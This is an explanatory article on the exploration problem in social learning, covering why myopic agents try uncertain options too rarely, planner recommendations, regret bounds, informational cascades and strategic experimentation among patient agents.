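# Exploration in social learning: why selfish agents try uncertain options too rarely, and how a planner can correct it

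## What is the exploration problem in social learning?

Social learning is the process by which people learn about their options from what others chose and how those choices turned out. For example, a traveller reads reviews before booking a hotel. The exploration problem is that people try unfamiliar options less often than would be best for the group, so a good option can stay untried forever. The first guest at a hotel with no reviews takes the whole risk of a bad night, while most of the benefit of learning whether the hotel is good goes to people who book later. The problem is studied in game theory and in mechanism design, the part of economics concerned with finding rules that lead self-interested people to a result that is good for the group.

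### Two options and a queue

In the standard model, people, called agents, arrive one at a time. Each agent chooses once between two options, often called "arms" after the lever of a slot machine, and collects a reward. The result is then available to later agents. At the start, nobody knows what either option is worth, but everyone has the same expectations. An option's *prior mean* is the average reward agents expect from it before anyone has tried it.

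*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) illustrates how the problem arises with a numerical example. There are two options, and each pays a fixed amount that is the same for everyone who takes it but unknown in advance. Option 1's amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 5, so its prior mean is 2. Option 2's amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between −5 and 5, so its prior mean is 0. The two amounts are independent.

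Suppose that every agent can see all earlier choices and results. Agent 1 knows only the prior means, which are 2 for option 1 and 0 for option 2, so it takes option 1. Say this gives a reward of 1. Agent 2 then replaces the expected 2 with the known 1. The expectation for option 2 is still 0 because nobody has tried it, so agent 2 also takes option 1 and gets 1. Every later agent faces the same choice as agent 2 and makes it the same way.

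If option 1 had paid −0.5, agent 2 would have switched to option 2. Everyone from agent 3 onwards would then have known both payoffs and chosen the better option. Agent 2 tries option 2 only if option 1 pays less than 0, the prior mean of option 2. Otherwise, nobody ever tries it. Perversely, this means that agents learn both payoffs only when the first one is bad.

*Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best on current information, and these agents only exploit. *Exploration* means choosing an option for the information it yields, even though another looks better now. Agent 2 would be exploring if it took option 2 after seeing option 1 give a reward of 1. If agent 2 switches because option 1 gave −0.5, it is still exploiting, even though its choice produces the first result for option 2.

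An agent who maximises only their own immediate expected reward is *myopic*. A myopic agent in this model makes no mistake, because they have no later choice in which to use what they learn, like someone who visits a city only once.

The *planner* is whoever sees all past choices and results and wants the highest total reward. Kremer and colleagues have sites such as TripAdvisor in mind. TripAdvisor earns its revenue from advertising and so benefits from having many visitors, and they argue that this brings its goal close to that of a benevolent planner. Treating such a site as a benevolent planner is an idealisation, though a common one in this literature. The planner can advise agents but cannot compel them, and it decides how much of the record they see. Under *full disclosure*, it shows every agent the whole record. Myopic agents then always take the option that currently looks best,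 which is called *greedy behaviour*. Showing agents nothing does not solve the problem either, because every agent would take option 1 based on its prior mean, even if it had given a reward of −1 to everyone before them.

There are two ways to judge how well a crowd does. One is to compare its outcome with the *first best*, the outcome a planner could reach if agents had to obey. The other is to measure its *regret*, the total reward lost compared with choosing the truly best option every time. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021), a textbook chapter on the subject, defines regret after T agents as T times the value of the better option, minus the agents' expected total reward.

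Suppose there are 100 agents, option 1 is worth 1, and option 2 is worth 4. Under full disclosure, all of them take option 1, and regret is 400 − 100 = 300. A planner whom agents had to obey would send agent 2 and everyone after to option 2, for a total of 397 and a regret of 3. Even this first best has some regret, because someone has to take the worse option before the planner knows which is better. The planner can also do worse than full disclosure. If option 2 were worth −3, sending agent 2 to try it would produce a regret of 4, compared with 0 under full disclosure.

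The two cases differ in how regret grows. The regret of 3 stays at 3 however many agents arrive later, while the regret of 300 rises by another 3 with each arrival. Regret that keeps rising in proportion to the number of agents usually means that the crowd stopped learning too soon. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) report in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* that this is the typical outcome in two-option problems, even when each agent makes several choices in a row.

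Agents can also get stuck on the worse option when payoffs are random rather than fixed. Banihashem and colleagues recall a classic case in which each option succeeds or fails at an unknown rate, and people have tried each one once. By bad luck, the better option failed and the worse one succeeded. Agents who choose the option with the higher average so far will all take the worse one. Its average may fall as failures come in, but that one success keeps it above zero, while the better option's average stays at zero because nobody tries it again.

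### Why the information is a public good

Agent 2 has seen that option 1 gives a reward of 1 and must decide whether to try option 2. If option 2 turns out to be worth 4, agent 2 and every later agent gain 3 each. If it turns out to be worth −3, agent 2 loses 4 relative to option 1, but later agents lose nothing because they return to option 1. The group's gain from a good result therefore grows with the number of later agents, but agent 2 considers only their own reward. They expect 0 from option 2 and are certain of 1 from option 1, so they choose option 1.

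That makes the result of a trial a public good. One agent's use of it leaves just as much for the next, and under full disclosure nobody can withhold it from agents who did nothing to produce it. People tend to provide too little of such goods when each decides alone. Agent 4,000 would willingly contribute to agent 2's experiment, but arrives too late to do so.

Selfish agents can try uncertain options too rarely even without free riding, the usual explanation for shortages of public goods. Kremer and colleagues point out that free riding plays no part in their model, because each agent chooses only once and cannot wait. Agent 2 would gain nothing if agent 3 tried option 2. In earlier models of "strategic experimentation", by contrast, long-lived agents watch one another's trials, and each would rather let the others take the risk. When people can delay their choice, waiting adds to the problem.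 Che and Hörner (2015) observe in *Optimal Design for Social Learning* that a good recommendation system may itself discourage early trials, since users would rather wait for other people's reports.

Platforms call one form of the exploration problem the "cold start" problem. Too few people try a new film or song by an unknown artist to show whether it deserves a larger audience. Making it free does not solve this. Streaming subscribers already pay nothing extra for one more title, but Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, note that watching it takes time they could have spent on something better known.

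The stakes can be much higher than an evening. Kremer and colleagues mention an Israeli court order that made the government reveal the outcomes of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The figures were far from statistically significant, yet parents overwhelmingly chose to have the operation abroad, and these transplants almost stopped in Israel. The parents may have been right, but when a hospital stops operating, it also stops producing the results needed to find out.

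### How it differs from an informational cascade

A sensible crowd can also end up on the wrong option through an informational cascade, which is better known than the exploration problem and easily confused with it. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), people also choose one after another. Each decides whether to adopt something that costs ½ and is worth either 1 or 0, with even odds. Each has a private signal about its value that is right more often than not, and sees what earlier people did but not their signals.

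Person 1 follows their clue. Person 2 infers that clue from person 1's decision, and tosses a coin if it conflicts with their own. If both adopt, person 3 adopts too, whatever their own clue, because two adoptions outweigh one clue. Person 3's choice therefore reveals nothing about their clue, so person 4 is in the same position, as is everyone after. This is an informational cascade: people find it best to follow those ahead of them and disregard their own clues. When clues are right 70 per cent of the time, the formula in the 1992 paper gives about a one in four chance that the crowd settles on the wrong choice. That is only slightly better than a person relying on a single clue, who would be wrong three times in ten.

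In a cascade, people have the information they need between them, but their actions don't pass it on. If everyone shared their private signal, later arrivals would almost surely choose correctly. In the exploration problem nobody has a private signal, and under full disclosure everyone can see all that is known. They still go wrong because nobody has learned the value of option 2. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *Bandit Social Learning*. A planner who could see all the signals in a cascade model and choose for everyone would only need to exploit, picking the best action on the evidence so far, while a planner in the exploration problem would also need to explore.

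So openness would fix a cascade but not a failure to explore. Cascades are also easier to reverse. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that they are fragile because they rest on a few early clues, so a small piece of public news can overturn them. But when a crowd has settled on an option known to yield 4, people will switch to option 2 only if news raises its expected value from 0 to above 4, and in this model such news comes only from somebody trying it.

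Real markets can fail both to pass on private signals and to generate new information. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), separates these failures and illustrates the second with an example in which everyone can see all past payoffs. One action pays either 1 or −1, and the other pays either 2 or −2. If the first is found to pay 1 and the second does not look promising, everyone can stay with the first and never learn that the second pays 2. The survey also cites work by Le, Subramanian and Berry in which more accurate reviews can make a wrong outcome more likely, because a reliable good review of one product discourages people from trying its rival.

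### Getting a crowd to produce what it shares

The users of a rating site are both the consumers of its information and its only source. The information they see today determines where they go, and therefore what information the site will have tomorrow. Kremer and colleagues call it naive to expect that perfect sharing over the internet will lead to the best outcome. People usually speak of the "wisdom of the crowd" as scattered knowledge that a crowd already has and somebody only needs to collect. In mechanism design, to "implement" an outcome is to set up rules under which self-interested people bring it about, so implementing the wisdom of the crowd means getting a crowd to generate the knowledge that it then shares.

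The navigation app Waze is an example of a firm that needs some of its users to try uncertain options. It can recommend the fastest route only if it has drivers on every possible route, and its president and co-founder has admitted that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road. If it did this very often, it would lose its users. The field began with the question of how often a planner can give such advice and still be believed.

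Economists and statisticians call the older, underlying choice problem a "bandit" problem, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines and learns about each only by playing it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the problem to a seller who does not know how customers will respond to different prices. He showed that even a seller who experiments optimally may never learn the best price. Leaving an option untried is therefore not always a mistake, since the trial may not be worth its cost. But unlike the agents in the queue, Rothschild's seller keeps the profits from what the experiments teach, and decides against experimenting only after weighing those profits against the cost.

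Slivkins credits two papers with turning this into a problem about advice, now known as "incentivized exploration". Kremer, Mansour and Perry published theirs in 2014. Che and Hörner had a first draft of theirs in November 2012 and published the final version five years later. In Kremer and colleagues' model, a single customer's experience reveals what an option is worth. In Che and Hörner's, the planner learns about a new product gradually, and good news arrives faster when more people try it. The planner must therefore decide how many users to send at each moment, as well as whether to send any.

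## How much exploration is best for society, and how much do selfish agents do?

We can find how much exploration is best for society by imagining a planner whom agents must obey. In the running example, option 1's value is between −1 and 5, and option 2's is between −5 and 5. Agent 1 has taken option 1, so that option's value, v, is now known. The planner must decide whether agent 2 should try option 2.

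### The break-even rule

If agent 2 tries option 2, they give up a guaranteed payoff of v for an uncertain payoff, R2, whose prior mean is 0, so they lose v on average. The planner then learns R2 exactly. Each later agent gains max(R2 − v, 0), because they can choose option 2 if R2 exceeds v and option 1 otherwise.

The trial breaks even when the later agents' expected gain equals agent 2's expected loss:

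(number of later agents) × E[max(R2 − v, 0)] = v − (prior mean of option 2)

Here E[…] is the average over all possible values of R2. Kremer and colleagues use this equation to find the break-even value of option 1's reward. If the reward is below that value, agent 2 should try option 2. If it is above, even a planner should stop exploring and keep everyone on option 1.

In the example, R2 is above v with probability (5 − v)/10, and then exceeds it by (5 − v)/2 on average. The expected gain per later agent is the product of the two, (5 − v)²/20. With n later agents, the break-even value therefore solves n(5 − v)² = 20v. For one later agent this becomes v² − 30v + 25 = 0, whose solution within option 1's range is 0.86.

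| Later agents counted | Break-even value of option 1 | Chance that agent 2 tries option 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (myopic agent) | 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 31% |
| 10 | 2.68 | 61% |
| 100 | 4.10 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 4.69 | 95% |

The last column shows the chance that option 1 pays less than the break-even value. A myopic agent's cut-off stays at 0 no matter how many agents choose after them.

The planner's cut-offs are high because small expected gains add up over many later agents. With 100 later agents, the planner would have agent 2 give up a certain 4.09 to try an option that pays 0 on average and has only a 9% chance of being better. When it is better, the improvement averages less than half a point, so each later agent gains an expected 0.04 or so. Together, the 100 agents gain slightly more than agent 2 expects to lose.

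The value of trying option 2 depends on how high its payoff could be, which its prior mean doesn't measure. If its payoff lay between −1 and 1 instead, the prior mean would still be 0, and a myopic agent would treat the option exactly as before. But the planner would never try option 2 once option 1 had yielded 1 or more, even with a million people still to choose, because option 2 could not be better.

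If a trial is worth making, the planner should make it at once, because agents who choose before the trial can't benefit from its result. The planner's cut-off falls near the end of the queue, and for the last agent it is the same as a myopic agent's. Even a planner with a very long queue sometimes leaves option 2 untried. The break-even value approaches 5 so slowly that halving the remaining distance takes about four times as many agents.

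### When results are noisy

One explorer is enough in the example because payoffs are fixed. Payoffs usually vary. For example, a good restaurant has bad evenings, and a good drug fails some patients. Suppose rewards vary between 0 and 1, and each option has a fixed but unknown average. The gap is the difference between the two averages. The planner now needs many trials to find the better option, and regret depends on how it schedules them.

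This is the standard bandit problem. According to Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), it was first applied to medical trials, where the aim was to get useful data while harming as few patients as possible. A doctor who assigns treatments in such a trial has a role similar to that of the planner in this section.

The simplest schedule is *explore-first*. The planner has N agents try each option, then sends everyone else to the one with the higher average. During the trials, N people get the worse option and lose at most 1 each. The planner may still pick the worse option afterwards, because an average of N results has a chance error of order 1/√N. In that case the two options were probably close, and each remaining agent loses about that much. Total regret is therefore of order N + T/√N, where T is the number of agents. The first term grows with N and the second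 shrinks. They balance at N = T^(2/3), where regret is also of order T^(2/3), ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

*Random exploration* spreads the trials over time. With probability t^(−1/3), the planner picks an option for agent number t by coin toss. Otherwise, the planner picks the option with the better average so far. The probability of a coin toss is 10% for agent 1,000 and 1% for agent 1,000,000. Regret is again of order T^(2/3).

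Both schedules fix the amount of exploration in advance, which wastes trials when one option is clearly better. If one drug cures nine patients in ten and the other cures one in ten, a few dozen patients are enough to tell, but explore-first keeps exploring until it reaches N. A planner who knew the gap between the cure rates could choose a better N. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that explore-first achieves only the T^(2/3) rate without that knowledge.

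*Adaptive elimination* solves this by using the results to determine when to stop. The planner keeps trying both options and calculates a margin of error around each average. When the two ranges no longer overlap, it drops the worse option for good. With many options, the planner can work in rounds. It tries each option a set number of times, drops those that are clearly doing badly, and gives the rest four times as many trials in the next round.

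Adaptive elimination has regret of order √T at worst. Detecting a gap of Δ between two options takes about 1/Δ² trials, and each trial of the worse option loses Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. The loss is largest when the gap is around 1/√T, which T agents can barely detect. Even if all of them took the worse option, they would lose about 1/√T each, or √T in total.

No schedule has a better worst-case rate. Slivkins gives a lower bound based on two nearly identical problems. One option averages ½ in both, while the other averages slightly more than ½ in the first problem and slightly less in the second. A planner needs many trials to tell which problem it faces, so every schedule does badly on at least one of them.

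| Number of agents, T | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) as a share of T | √T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 464 | 4.6% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 215,443 | 0.2% | 10,000 |

With a million agents, then, explore-first assigns about 10,000 of them, or 1%, to the worse option during its trials. After 10,000 trials of each option, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of at most 0.007. The planner could still confuse two options that are almost equally good, but each later agent would lose little from that mistake.

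The constants these rates leave out can matter. Slivkins's proof uses very cautious margins of error. Using them with a million agents and a gap of 0.1, adaptive elimination would try each option about 11,000 times before stopping, slightly more than explore-first. With a gap of 0.5, it would stop after about 440 trials of each, and regret would be about 220, compared with 5,000 for explore-first.

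### A planner needs to command only the explorers

Random exploration requires very little obedience from agents. When the planner is not exploring, it picks the option with the better average so far. Myopic agents who can see all the results would usually choose the same option themselves, at least once there are enough results to outweigh their prior expectations. The planner therefore needs to give orders only to the explorers.

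Over a million agents, the probabilities t^(−1/3) add up to about 15,000. The coin therefore determines the choice of 1.5% of people, and only about half of those take the option that looks worse. Everyone else chooses the option that looks better, as they would have anyway, but with better information. So a planner who could tell this small share of people which option to take, and who published the results, would teach everyone which option is better. A recommendation site doesn't have the power to order even these few people to take an option.

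The share of agents who explore should fall over time. If the planner chose by coin toss for 1% of agents forever, one agent in 200 would still get the worse option long after it was clear which option was better. Regret would again grow in proportion to T, although slowly.

### How much greedy agents lose

Suppose the planner has no power and everyone sees the full record. In the running example with fixed payoffs, greedy agents try option 2 only if option 1's payoff is below 0, which happens with probability 1/6. With probability 5/6, they never try option 2.

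Leaving option 2 untried often does no harm, because option 1 is the better one in three-quarters of those cases. In the other quarter, which is about 21% of all cases, option 2's payoff would have been 1.67 higher on average. Averaged over all cases, each later agent gets about 0.35 less than someone who knows both payoffs.

An agent who sees no results takes option 1 and gets 2 on average. An agent who knows both payoffs averages 2.6, and a later agent under full disclosure averages about 2.25. Full disclosure therefore provides only about 40% of the gain from complete information.

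Even a crude order to always send agent 2 to option 2, whatever option 1 has yielded, would do better than full disclosure. Agent 2 would have refused in five cases out of six, and loses 2.5 on average in those cases, or 2.08 averaged over all cases. Each later agent gains 0.35, so the total gain exceeds agent 2's loss once there are six later agents. With 1,000 later agents, total expected regret is 3.2 under this order and about 348 under full disclosure.

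### Proof that greedy agents can fail

The failure can also occur when payoffs are random and the numbers differ from those in the example. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that agents know the prior distribution of the options' average rewards, and that option 1 has the higher prior mean. Under full disclosure, the probability that nobody ever tries option 2 is at least the difference between the two prior means. If these means are 0.6 and 0.5, this probability is at least 10%, regardless of how many agents arrive or how noisy the rewards are.

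Banihashem and colleagues credit the proof to Mark Sellke. It tracks the *expected lead* of option 1, which is how much more agents expect from option 1 than from option 2, given all the results so far.

1. Before anyone has chosen, the expected lead equals the difference between the prior means. Call this d.
2. Agents take option 2 only when the expected lead is zero or negative.
3. Each new result can move the lead up or down, but nobody can predict which. If agents had reason to think that the next result would raise the lead on average, they would have raised it already. The average of the next lead, over all the results that might come, therefore equals the present lead. A process with this property is called a martingale.
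4. Stop the process when somebody first takes option 2, or after the last agent if nobody does. The average lead at the stopping point is still d. This is the optional stopping theorem, and it is also why a gambler in a fair game cannot make an expected profit by choosing when to leave the table.
5. That average covers two kinds of history. In histories where somebody took option 2, the lead at that moment was zero or less. In the others, it is at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. So d can be no larger than the probability that nobody takes option 2, multiplied by 1.

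The true probability of failure can be much higher than this lower bound. If we rescale the running example so that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the prior means are 0.7 and 0.5. The theorem then guarantees a failure probability of at least 20%, while the actual probability is 83%.

The theorem does not by itself show that regret grows with T, because leaving option 2 untried causes no regret if it is the worse option. We also need the fact that agents who never try option 2 learn nothing about it. If the two options' values are independent, the agents' choice to ignore option 2 is therefore no evidence that it is bad.

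To turn this into a bound, choose a small number α such that option 1's average is at least 1 − 2α with probability no more than d/2. Then, with probability at least d/2, agents never try option 2 and option 1's average is below 1 − 2α. Let p be the probability that option 2's average is above 1 − α. When all three events occur, every agent loses at least α. Expected regret is therefore at least T × α × p × d/2. Only T depends on the number of agents, so regret grows in proportion to it.

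This second bound shows that the loss per agent does not shrink to zero, but it is very loose. In the running example, α and p are both 0.03 after rescaling, and the guaranteed loss is about 0.0009 per agent in the original units. The actual loss for later agents is 0.35, almost 400 times as much.

The theorem also holds when the two options' values are correlated, but in that case it may not imply that regret grows. For example, if the two averages always add up to the same known total, people can learn what option 2 is worth by trying only option 1.

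Banihashem and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of options. For any group of options, the probability that agents never try any of them is at least the expected difference between the best option outside the group and the best one inside it. Agents can therefore ignore a whole class of unfamiliar products, even if one of them is excellent.

### Optimists, pessimists and other biased agents

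Real people do not calculate like the agents in this proof, and their mistakes might make them explore more. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem and colleagues examine which mistakes would help. Their agents all start with the same number of early results for each option, such as reviews by journalists. Each agent then scores every option and takes the one with the highest score. An unbiased agent's score is the average result so far. A biased agent's score can differ from that average by up to √(η/n) in either direction, where n is the number of results for that option and η sets how strong the bias can be. The bias can therefore be larger when an option has fewer results.

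Suppose that a popular option has averaged 0.55 over 400 results and a neglected one has averaged 0.40 over 16.

| Type of agent | Score of the popular option | Score of the neglected option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Pessimist, η = 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Mild optimist, η = 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.525 |
| Stronger optimist, η = 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Only the stronger optimist tries the neglected option. The pessimist is even less willing to try it than the unbiased agent, because pessimism counts most against the option with the fewest results.

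Unbiased agents can fail even after a good deal of early evidence. This happens if the better option's early average comes out somewhat too low and the worse option's average never falls far enough to make people switch. Banihashem and colleagues show that when the gap between the options is small, the probability of this is at least of order 1/√N, where N is the number of early results for each option. For 100 early results, that is one in ten multiplied by a constant that the paper does not specify. This is much more likely than every early result of the better option being bad, which has a chance of less than one in 10^30 for 100 results and an option that succeeds half the time.

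No degree of pessimism helps. The paper's guaranteed minimum probability of failure has the same form for pessimists as for unbiased agents, and pessimists did worse in its simulations. The simulations included 1,000 runs of each case, with success rates of 45% and 55% for the two options in one setting and 49% and 51% in another. Crowds often got stuck on the worse option, and this happened more often when agents were less optimistic.

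Optimism helps because an option that people have abandoned keeps its large bonus while the popular option's bonus shrinks. As optimism η rises, the part of regret that grows in proportion to the number of agents, T, falls exponentially. But no fixed η removes it, because the better option may always start so badly that its bonus can't make up for it. To remove it, η must grow with the logarithm of T. Agents that optimistic would behave like UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that always takes the option with the highest plausible average and has close to the lowest possible regret.

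The failure result also covers many other habits. Agents may give extra weight to recent reviews, have a favourite option, or choose at random when they cannot tell the options apart. If their scores stay within the permitted range and η does not grow with the number of agents, almost all of them end up choosing the worse option with a probability that does not shrink with T.

Only a fraction q of agents need to be optimistic. They eventually collect enough results on the better option to convince the others, who can see them. A smaller q mostly means a longer wait, because the loss from learning grows in proportion to 1/q. These optimists explore as the planner's 1% do, but without being told to. Banihashem and colleagues call optimism a well-documented bias but do not claim that optimists are typical. There is also no guarantee that a site's optimists are optimistic enough.

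### When one option gives clues about another

In many settings, trying one option also reveals something about the others, unlike in most of the cases so far. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the example of an investor who buys one stock but can see how all the others performed, and so has no need to explore. A shop learns less from a sale, but it can infer that a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower price.

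Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when such clues are enough for greedy choice to succeed, meaning that regret grows more slowly than in proportion to time. They assume that agents know the structure of the problem, which is the set of possible combinations of averages. Agents find the possible combination that best fits past results, then take the option with the highest average in it.

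Whether selfish agents can stay stuck on a worse option depends on whether there is a *decoy*. Suppose that agents have settled on a worse option and know its average exactly. A decoy is another possible state of the world in which that option has the same average but is the best one available. If there is a decoy, agents who keep choosing the worse option may never see anything that contradicts their belief that it is best. Without one, knowing the option's average proves that it is not the best, so agents leave it.

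For example, suppose that two options' averages must add up to 1. If one is known to average 0.4, the other must average 0.6 and is therefore better. There is no decoy, so greedy agents succeed. Without that rule, the other option might average only 0.3, so agents can stay with the first forever.

Knowing more about the structure does not always remove the decoy. Suppose a hotel's quality is the sum of two effects. A central location adds 0.5 and an outlying one subtracts 0.5, while a new building adds 0.25 and an old one subtracts 0.25. New central hotels are the best, at 0.75, and old central hotels are worth 0.25. Guests know that quality is such a sum, but not the sizes of the effects or which kind of building is better. If they keep going to old central hotels, they learn only that the two effects add up to 0.25 there. The sum would be the same if a central location added 0.125 and an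 old building added 0.125, in which case old central hotels would be the best. Guests cannot rule this out from reviews of old central hotels, however many there are.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy choice succeeds if there is no decoy. If there is one, agents have some chance of getting stuck on it for ever, even if they start with one result for every option. The successes are weak evidence for greedy choice, because almost any sensible method also succeeds without a decoy. Decoys are common. They exist in almost all cases where rewards are a sum of features, as with the hotels. The same is true when similar options have similar rewards, or when rewards follow a polynomial curve.

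The proof shows only that this chance is above zero. The guaranteed minimum shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows or as the possible averages get closer together, and it can be negligible in practice. Slivkins and colleagues note that greedy methods have had mixed results in large-scale experiments, doing well in some settings. Earlier work they cite found that greedy choice can do well when very many options are nearly optimal. In a city with thousands of good restaurants, for example, it matters little if people never try most of them.

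The main exceptions in the 2025 paper are problems in which circumstances vary visibly from one agent to the next. If the reward is a sum of the effects of separate features, and those features vary enough, greedy agents learn the size of every effect without deliberately exploring. If agents know only that similar cases have similar rewards, this variation is usually not enough, because results in one case reveal too little about very different ones.

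## Do patience, varied tastes or sparse contact solve the problem without a planner?

The agents in the queue choose once, have the same tastes and see every earlier result. Real people often choose more than once, differ in their tastes and hear from only a few others. Each of these differences can produce some exploration without a planner.

### Patient people who watch each other

Someone who will choose again has a reason to explore, because they can use what they learn. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) extended the bandit problem to several long-lived players who face the same options and learn from one another's trials. Each player wants to learn more but would prefer that someone else try the uncertain options.

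Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, simplified this problem enough to solve it exactly. One of their examples is a group of oil companies that divide their effort between an old field and an unexplored site, which is either rich or barren for all of them. A rich site produces discoveries at random times and a barren one produces none, so the first discovery proves to all the companies that they should move there. As long as nobody finds anything, they all gradually become more pessimistic about the site.

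At some point the companies should give up. For a group of N companies that cooperate, this point is the belief

μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

where "belief" means the probability that the site is rich. Here s is the yearly yield of the old field, g is the average yearly yield of a rich site, and μ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a rich site produces discoveries. Setting N to 1 gives the stopping point of a lone company.

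Suppose the old field yields 1 a year and a rich site yields an average of 2 a year, from one big discovery about every ten years. The companies discount the future at 10% a year, so μ is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(N + 2). They start with a 50% belief that the new site is rich. Even at that belief, a myopic company would see no advantage in drilling there, and it would stop as soon as its belief fell below 50%.

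| Cooperating companies | Belief at which they stop | Total years of drilling before they stop | Chance of abandoning a rich site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 6.9 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 11.0 | 33% |
| 5 | 14% | 17.9 | 17% |
| 10 | 8% | 24.0 | 9% |

A larger group should persist for longer because more companies benefit from a discovery. But selfish companies that all follow the same strategy, based only on their current belief, stop when that belief falls to 33%, however many of them there are. Five such companies do 6.9 years of drilling in total and abandon a rich site half the time, as one company would.

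For example, when the belief of five companies has fallen almost to 14%, a year's drilling at the new site costs a company about 0.71 in lost income. The information is worth about 0.14 to each of the five, so together they break even. But the company that drills pays the whole cost and gets only a fifth of the benefit, so it would have stopped drilling long before its belief fell this far.

Selfish companies also explore slowly, because each waits for the others. In this example, all five drill at full effort only while their belief is above 48%. At 40%, each puts about 3% of its effort into the new site, so together they explore at about a sixth of the rate of one company on its own.

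Bolton and Harris found an opposing force, the *encouragement effect*. A player may explore more today because a good result would lead others to explore tomorrow, and their results would be useful too. The oil example lacks this effect because the only result that could encourage others is a discovery, which leaves nothing more to learn.

### Threats, turns and secrets

When good news is less conclusive, the encouragement effect returns but may not be large. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) gives a numerical case with five players. A lone player would stop exploring at a belief of 45%, and a cooperating group at 27%. Selfish players who respond only to the current belief explore at less than full effort once it falls below 53% and stop at 40%.

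Hörner and colleagues show that players can do much better if they also respond to one another's past behaviour. Each player explores as long as everyone else does. If one player stops, the others stop too, and the player who stopped then has no reason to explore alone. A player who stops therefore gives up the information from everyone's trials, not just their own. This is the comparison a planner would make, and in the numerical case the group can keep exploring down to 27%.

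The threat to stop exploring works only if the players would carry it out. When news arrives in small steps, one good result leaves them unsure, so the threat remains believable. But when a single success settles the matter, as an oil discovery does, no company would stay away from a site it knows to be rich just to punish a rival. In that case, even in the best equilibrium, players stop exploring at the same belief as a lone player would, although they can explore at full speed until then. The result also requires players to react to one another almost at once. In a laboratory test that Hörner and colleagues cite, Hoelzemann and Klein rejected the hypothesis that people played this best equilibrium, finding that their subjects took turns instead.

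Taking turns can help. Keller and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which players alternate in ever shorter spells, so that nobody is ever the last to explore. The players explore almost as much in total as a cooperating group would, though still too slowly. But the equilibrium requires infinitely many switches in a finite time, and Hörner and colleagues point out that it has no equivalent when players can switch only at fixed intervals.

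Keeping results private may encourage more exploration than either. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) studies two players who take turns choosing and see each other's choices but not the results. A player who has had a success keeps choosing the risky option, so someone watching can't tell whether the other player has succeeded or is still trying. Because of this doubt, a player who has had only failures can keep the other hopeful and exploring by trying the risky option again.

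With public results, the two players together make only as many failed trials as a lone player would before giving up. Renault and colleagues prove that the players never make fewer than this when results are private. If neither player randomises, they make at least the number that would be best for the pair, and at most twice that number. So hiding results can remove the shortage of exploration and even cause an excess. The proof depends on the players being unable to talk, and on each having later chances to use what the other reveals.

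### People who stay for a few choices

Hotel guests and shoppers rarely deal with one another over a long period. A more realistic example of patience is a visitor who makes several choices over a week and then leaves. Banihashem and colleagues (2026) study a sequence of such visitors. Each sees all the results of earlier visitors, makes a fixed number of choices, and cares only about their own stay.

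Visitors who make several choices do explore. Suppose that one option is known to succeed 60% of the time, while the success rate of a new one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A visitor with one choice takes the known option, since the new one is expected to succeed only 50% of the time. For a visitor with five choices, trying the new option first means giving up 0.1 expected successes on that choice. If the trial succeeds, the estimate for the new option rises to 67%, and the visitor can expect to gain at least 0.27 successes over the other four choices. Since the trial has an even chance of succeeding, the expected gain is at least 0.13 successes, which is more than the 0.1 given up.

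If the trial fails, however, the estimate falls to 33% and the visitor goes back to the known option. The next visitor also has five choices, but would need two successes in a row just to bring the estimate back up to 60%, so another trial isn't worthwhile for them or for any later visitor. If the new option really succeeds 80% of the time, the first trial has a one in five chance of failing, after which nobody tries the option again. Each later choice then yields 0.2 fewer successes on average, so regret grows in proportion to the number of visitors.

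Longer stays make this less likely but do not rule it out. For any length of stay, a long enough run of failures would leave the option looking worse even if it then succeeded on every remaining choice but the last. No visitor will start on it after that. Such a run is possible unless the option never fails. When both options are uncertain, the proof must also show that the leading option can keep its good reputation, which it does with a martingale argument like the one for agents who choose only once.

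Banihashem and colleagues prove that this can happen for every starting belief in their two-option model, as long as choosing takes little enough effort. This holds whether visitors care about their total, best or worst reward. For example, someone trying several prompts to get one good image from an AI system cares about the best result, while someone using a driving assistant may care most about the worst. The proven minimum chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the length of the stay, and how fast the true chance shrinks is an open question.

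Visitors can explore enough without a planner, but only under narrow assumptions. If both payoffs are fixed and a visitor who chooses twice cares only about the better result, the first visitor tries both options, which solves the problem. With random rewards, a visitor who has already had the one success they wanted has nothing more at stake and may try anything, which would also keep exploration going. But if each choice takes a little effort and visitors are free to stop, they stop after that success.

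### People who want different things

The first person to try an unpopular option may be following their own tastes rather than making a sacrifice. A vegetarian tries the new vegetarian restaurant, and their review helps people who would not have gone first.

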